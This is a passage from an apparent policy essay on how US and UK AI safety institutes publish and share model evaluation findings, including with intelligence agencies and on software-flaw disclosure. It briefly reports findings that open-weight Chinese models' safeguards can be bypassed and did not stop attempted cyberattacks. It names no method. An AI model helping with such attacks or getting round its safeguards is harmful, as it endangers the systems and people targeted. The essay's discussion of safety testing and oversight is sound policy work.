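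This argument justifies delaying some reports and removing details from others, but not withholding every finding about American models, especially when developers publish accounts of their own models' dangerous abilities. The center's report on a Chinese model shows how much it can safely disclose. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and that people who run the model themselves can bypass the safeguards anyway. Officials could reply that nobody can keep an open-weight model's abilities secret for long and that American companies need the warning. But those companies use far more American models than Chinese ones.

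Members of both parties have objected. In a June letter from his office (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican, accepted the concerns about theft and sabotage but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the block on reports. Khanna also wrote that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda, although the administration had told it in its AI plan to study them. Publishing those findings seems unlikely to help an attacker.

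The pause was supposed to last until officials had implemented the order. They finished the order's testing framework in August, but it remains unpublished, and in early December the list still had no new evaluation of an American model. A better rule would require a short public summary of each evaluation within a fixed period after the model's release. An official who wanted to withhold a summary would have to sign written reasons, send them to the congressional committees that oversee the center, and review the decision every 90 days.

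### Sharing findings with other governments

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Because the institutes worked together and published quickly, defenders could learn this at about the time anyone could first download the model.

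Joint testing also strengthens a clean result. If two institutes each run the same test 1,500 times and find no misbehaviour, together they can rule out a rate half as high as either could alone. They can combine their results this way only if they used the same tasks and gave the model the same tools, so the international network's work on common methods has practical value.

Kimi K3 was an easy case for sharing because neither government had a reason to protect Moonshot. Sharing is harder when the developer is American, as the White House showed in September when it asked to test such models first. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the center to share information with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. The AI Act allows the Commission to give confidential information to foreign "regulatory authorities" under agreements that protect it. AISI and CAISSI are not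 regulators, so the Commission may need a different legal basis for sharing trade secrets with them.

A standing agreement could set out what each partner sends automatically. Governments could exchange the model's name, the tests they ran and a summary of the results within days, but share working attack methods only with partners that have a specific need for them. The receiving government should not pass anything on without the sender's consent, as is already normal practice between intelligence services.

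### Sharing findings with intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies know which attacks foreign governments are planning and can tell civilian testers what to look for. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer reports that a former GCHQ official became AISI's interim director in 2025. In the United States, the June order lets the NSA's director decide when officials may share assessments of AI models with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office.

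Because the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, it sometimes benefits from keeping a software flaw secret. It reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but in April hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. Many computers still lacked the fix when criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack in May, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

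AI models can now find security flaws in software in large numbers, and an agency that oversees their testing will see many of these flaws first. American officials already have a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. When a developer lends its model for safety testing, the testers should by default report any flaws it finds to the software's maker, and those flaws should not go through the government's process. Otherwise, developers will reasonably suspect that they are helping an intelligence agency find flaws to exploit.

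Classified findings also have to reach people without security clearance, including most of a developer's engineers and the people who run a hospital's computers. Intelligence officers often write the sensitive sources and methods above a line on the page and a version for wider release below it. The NSA could do the same with a dangerous test result, and CAISI could then send the lower part to the developer, AISI and the likely targets on the same day.
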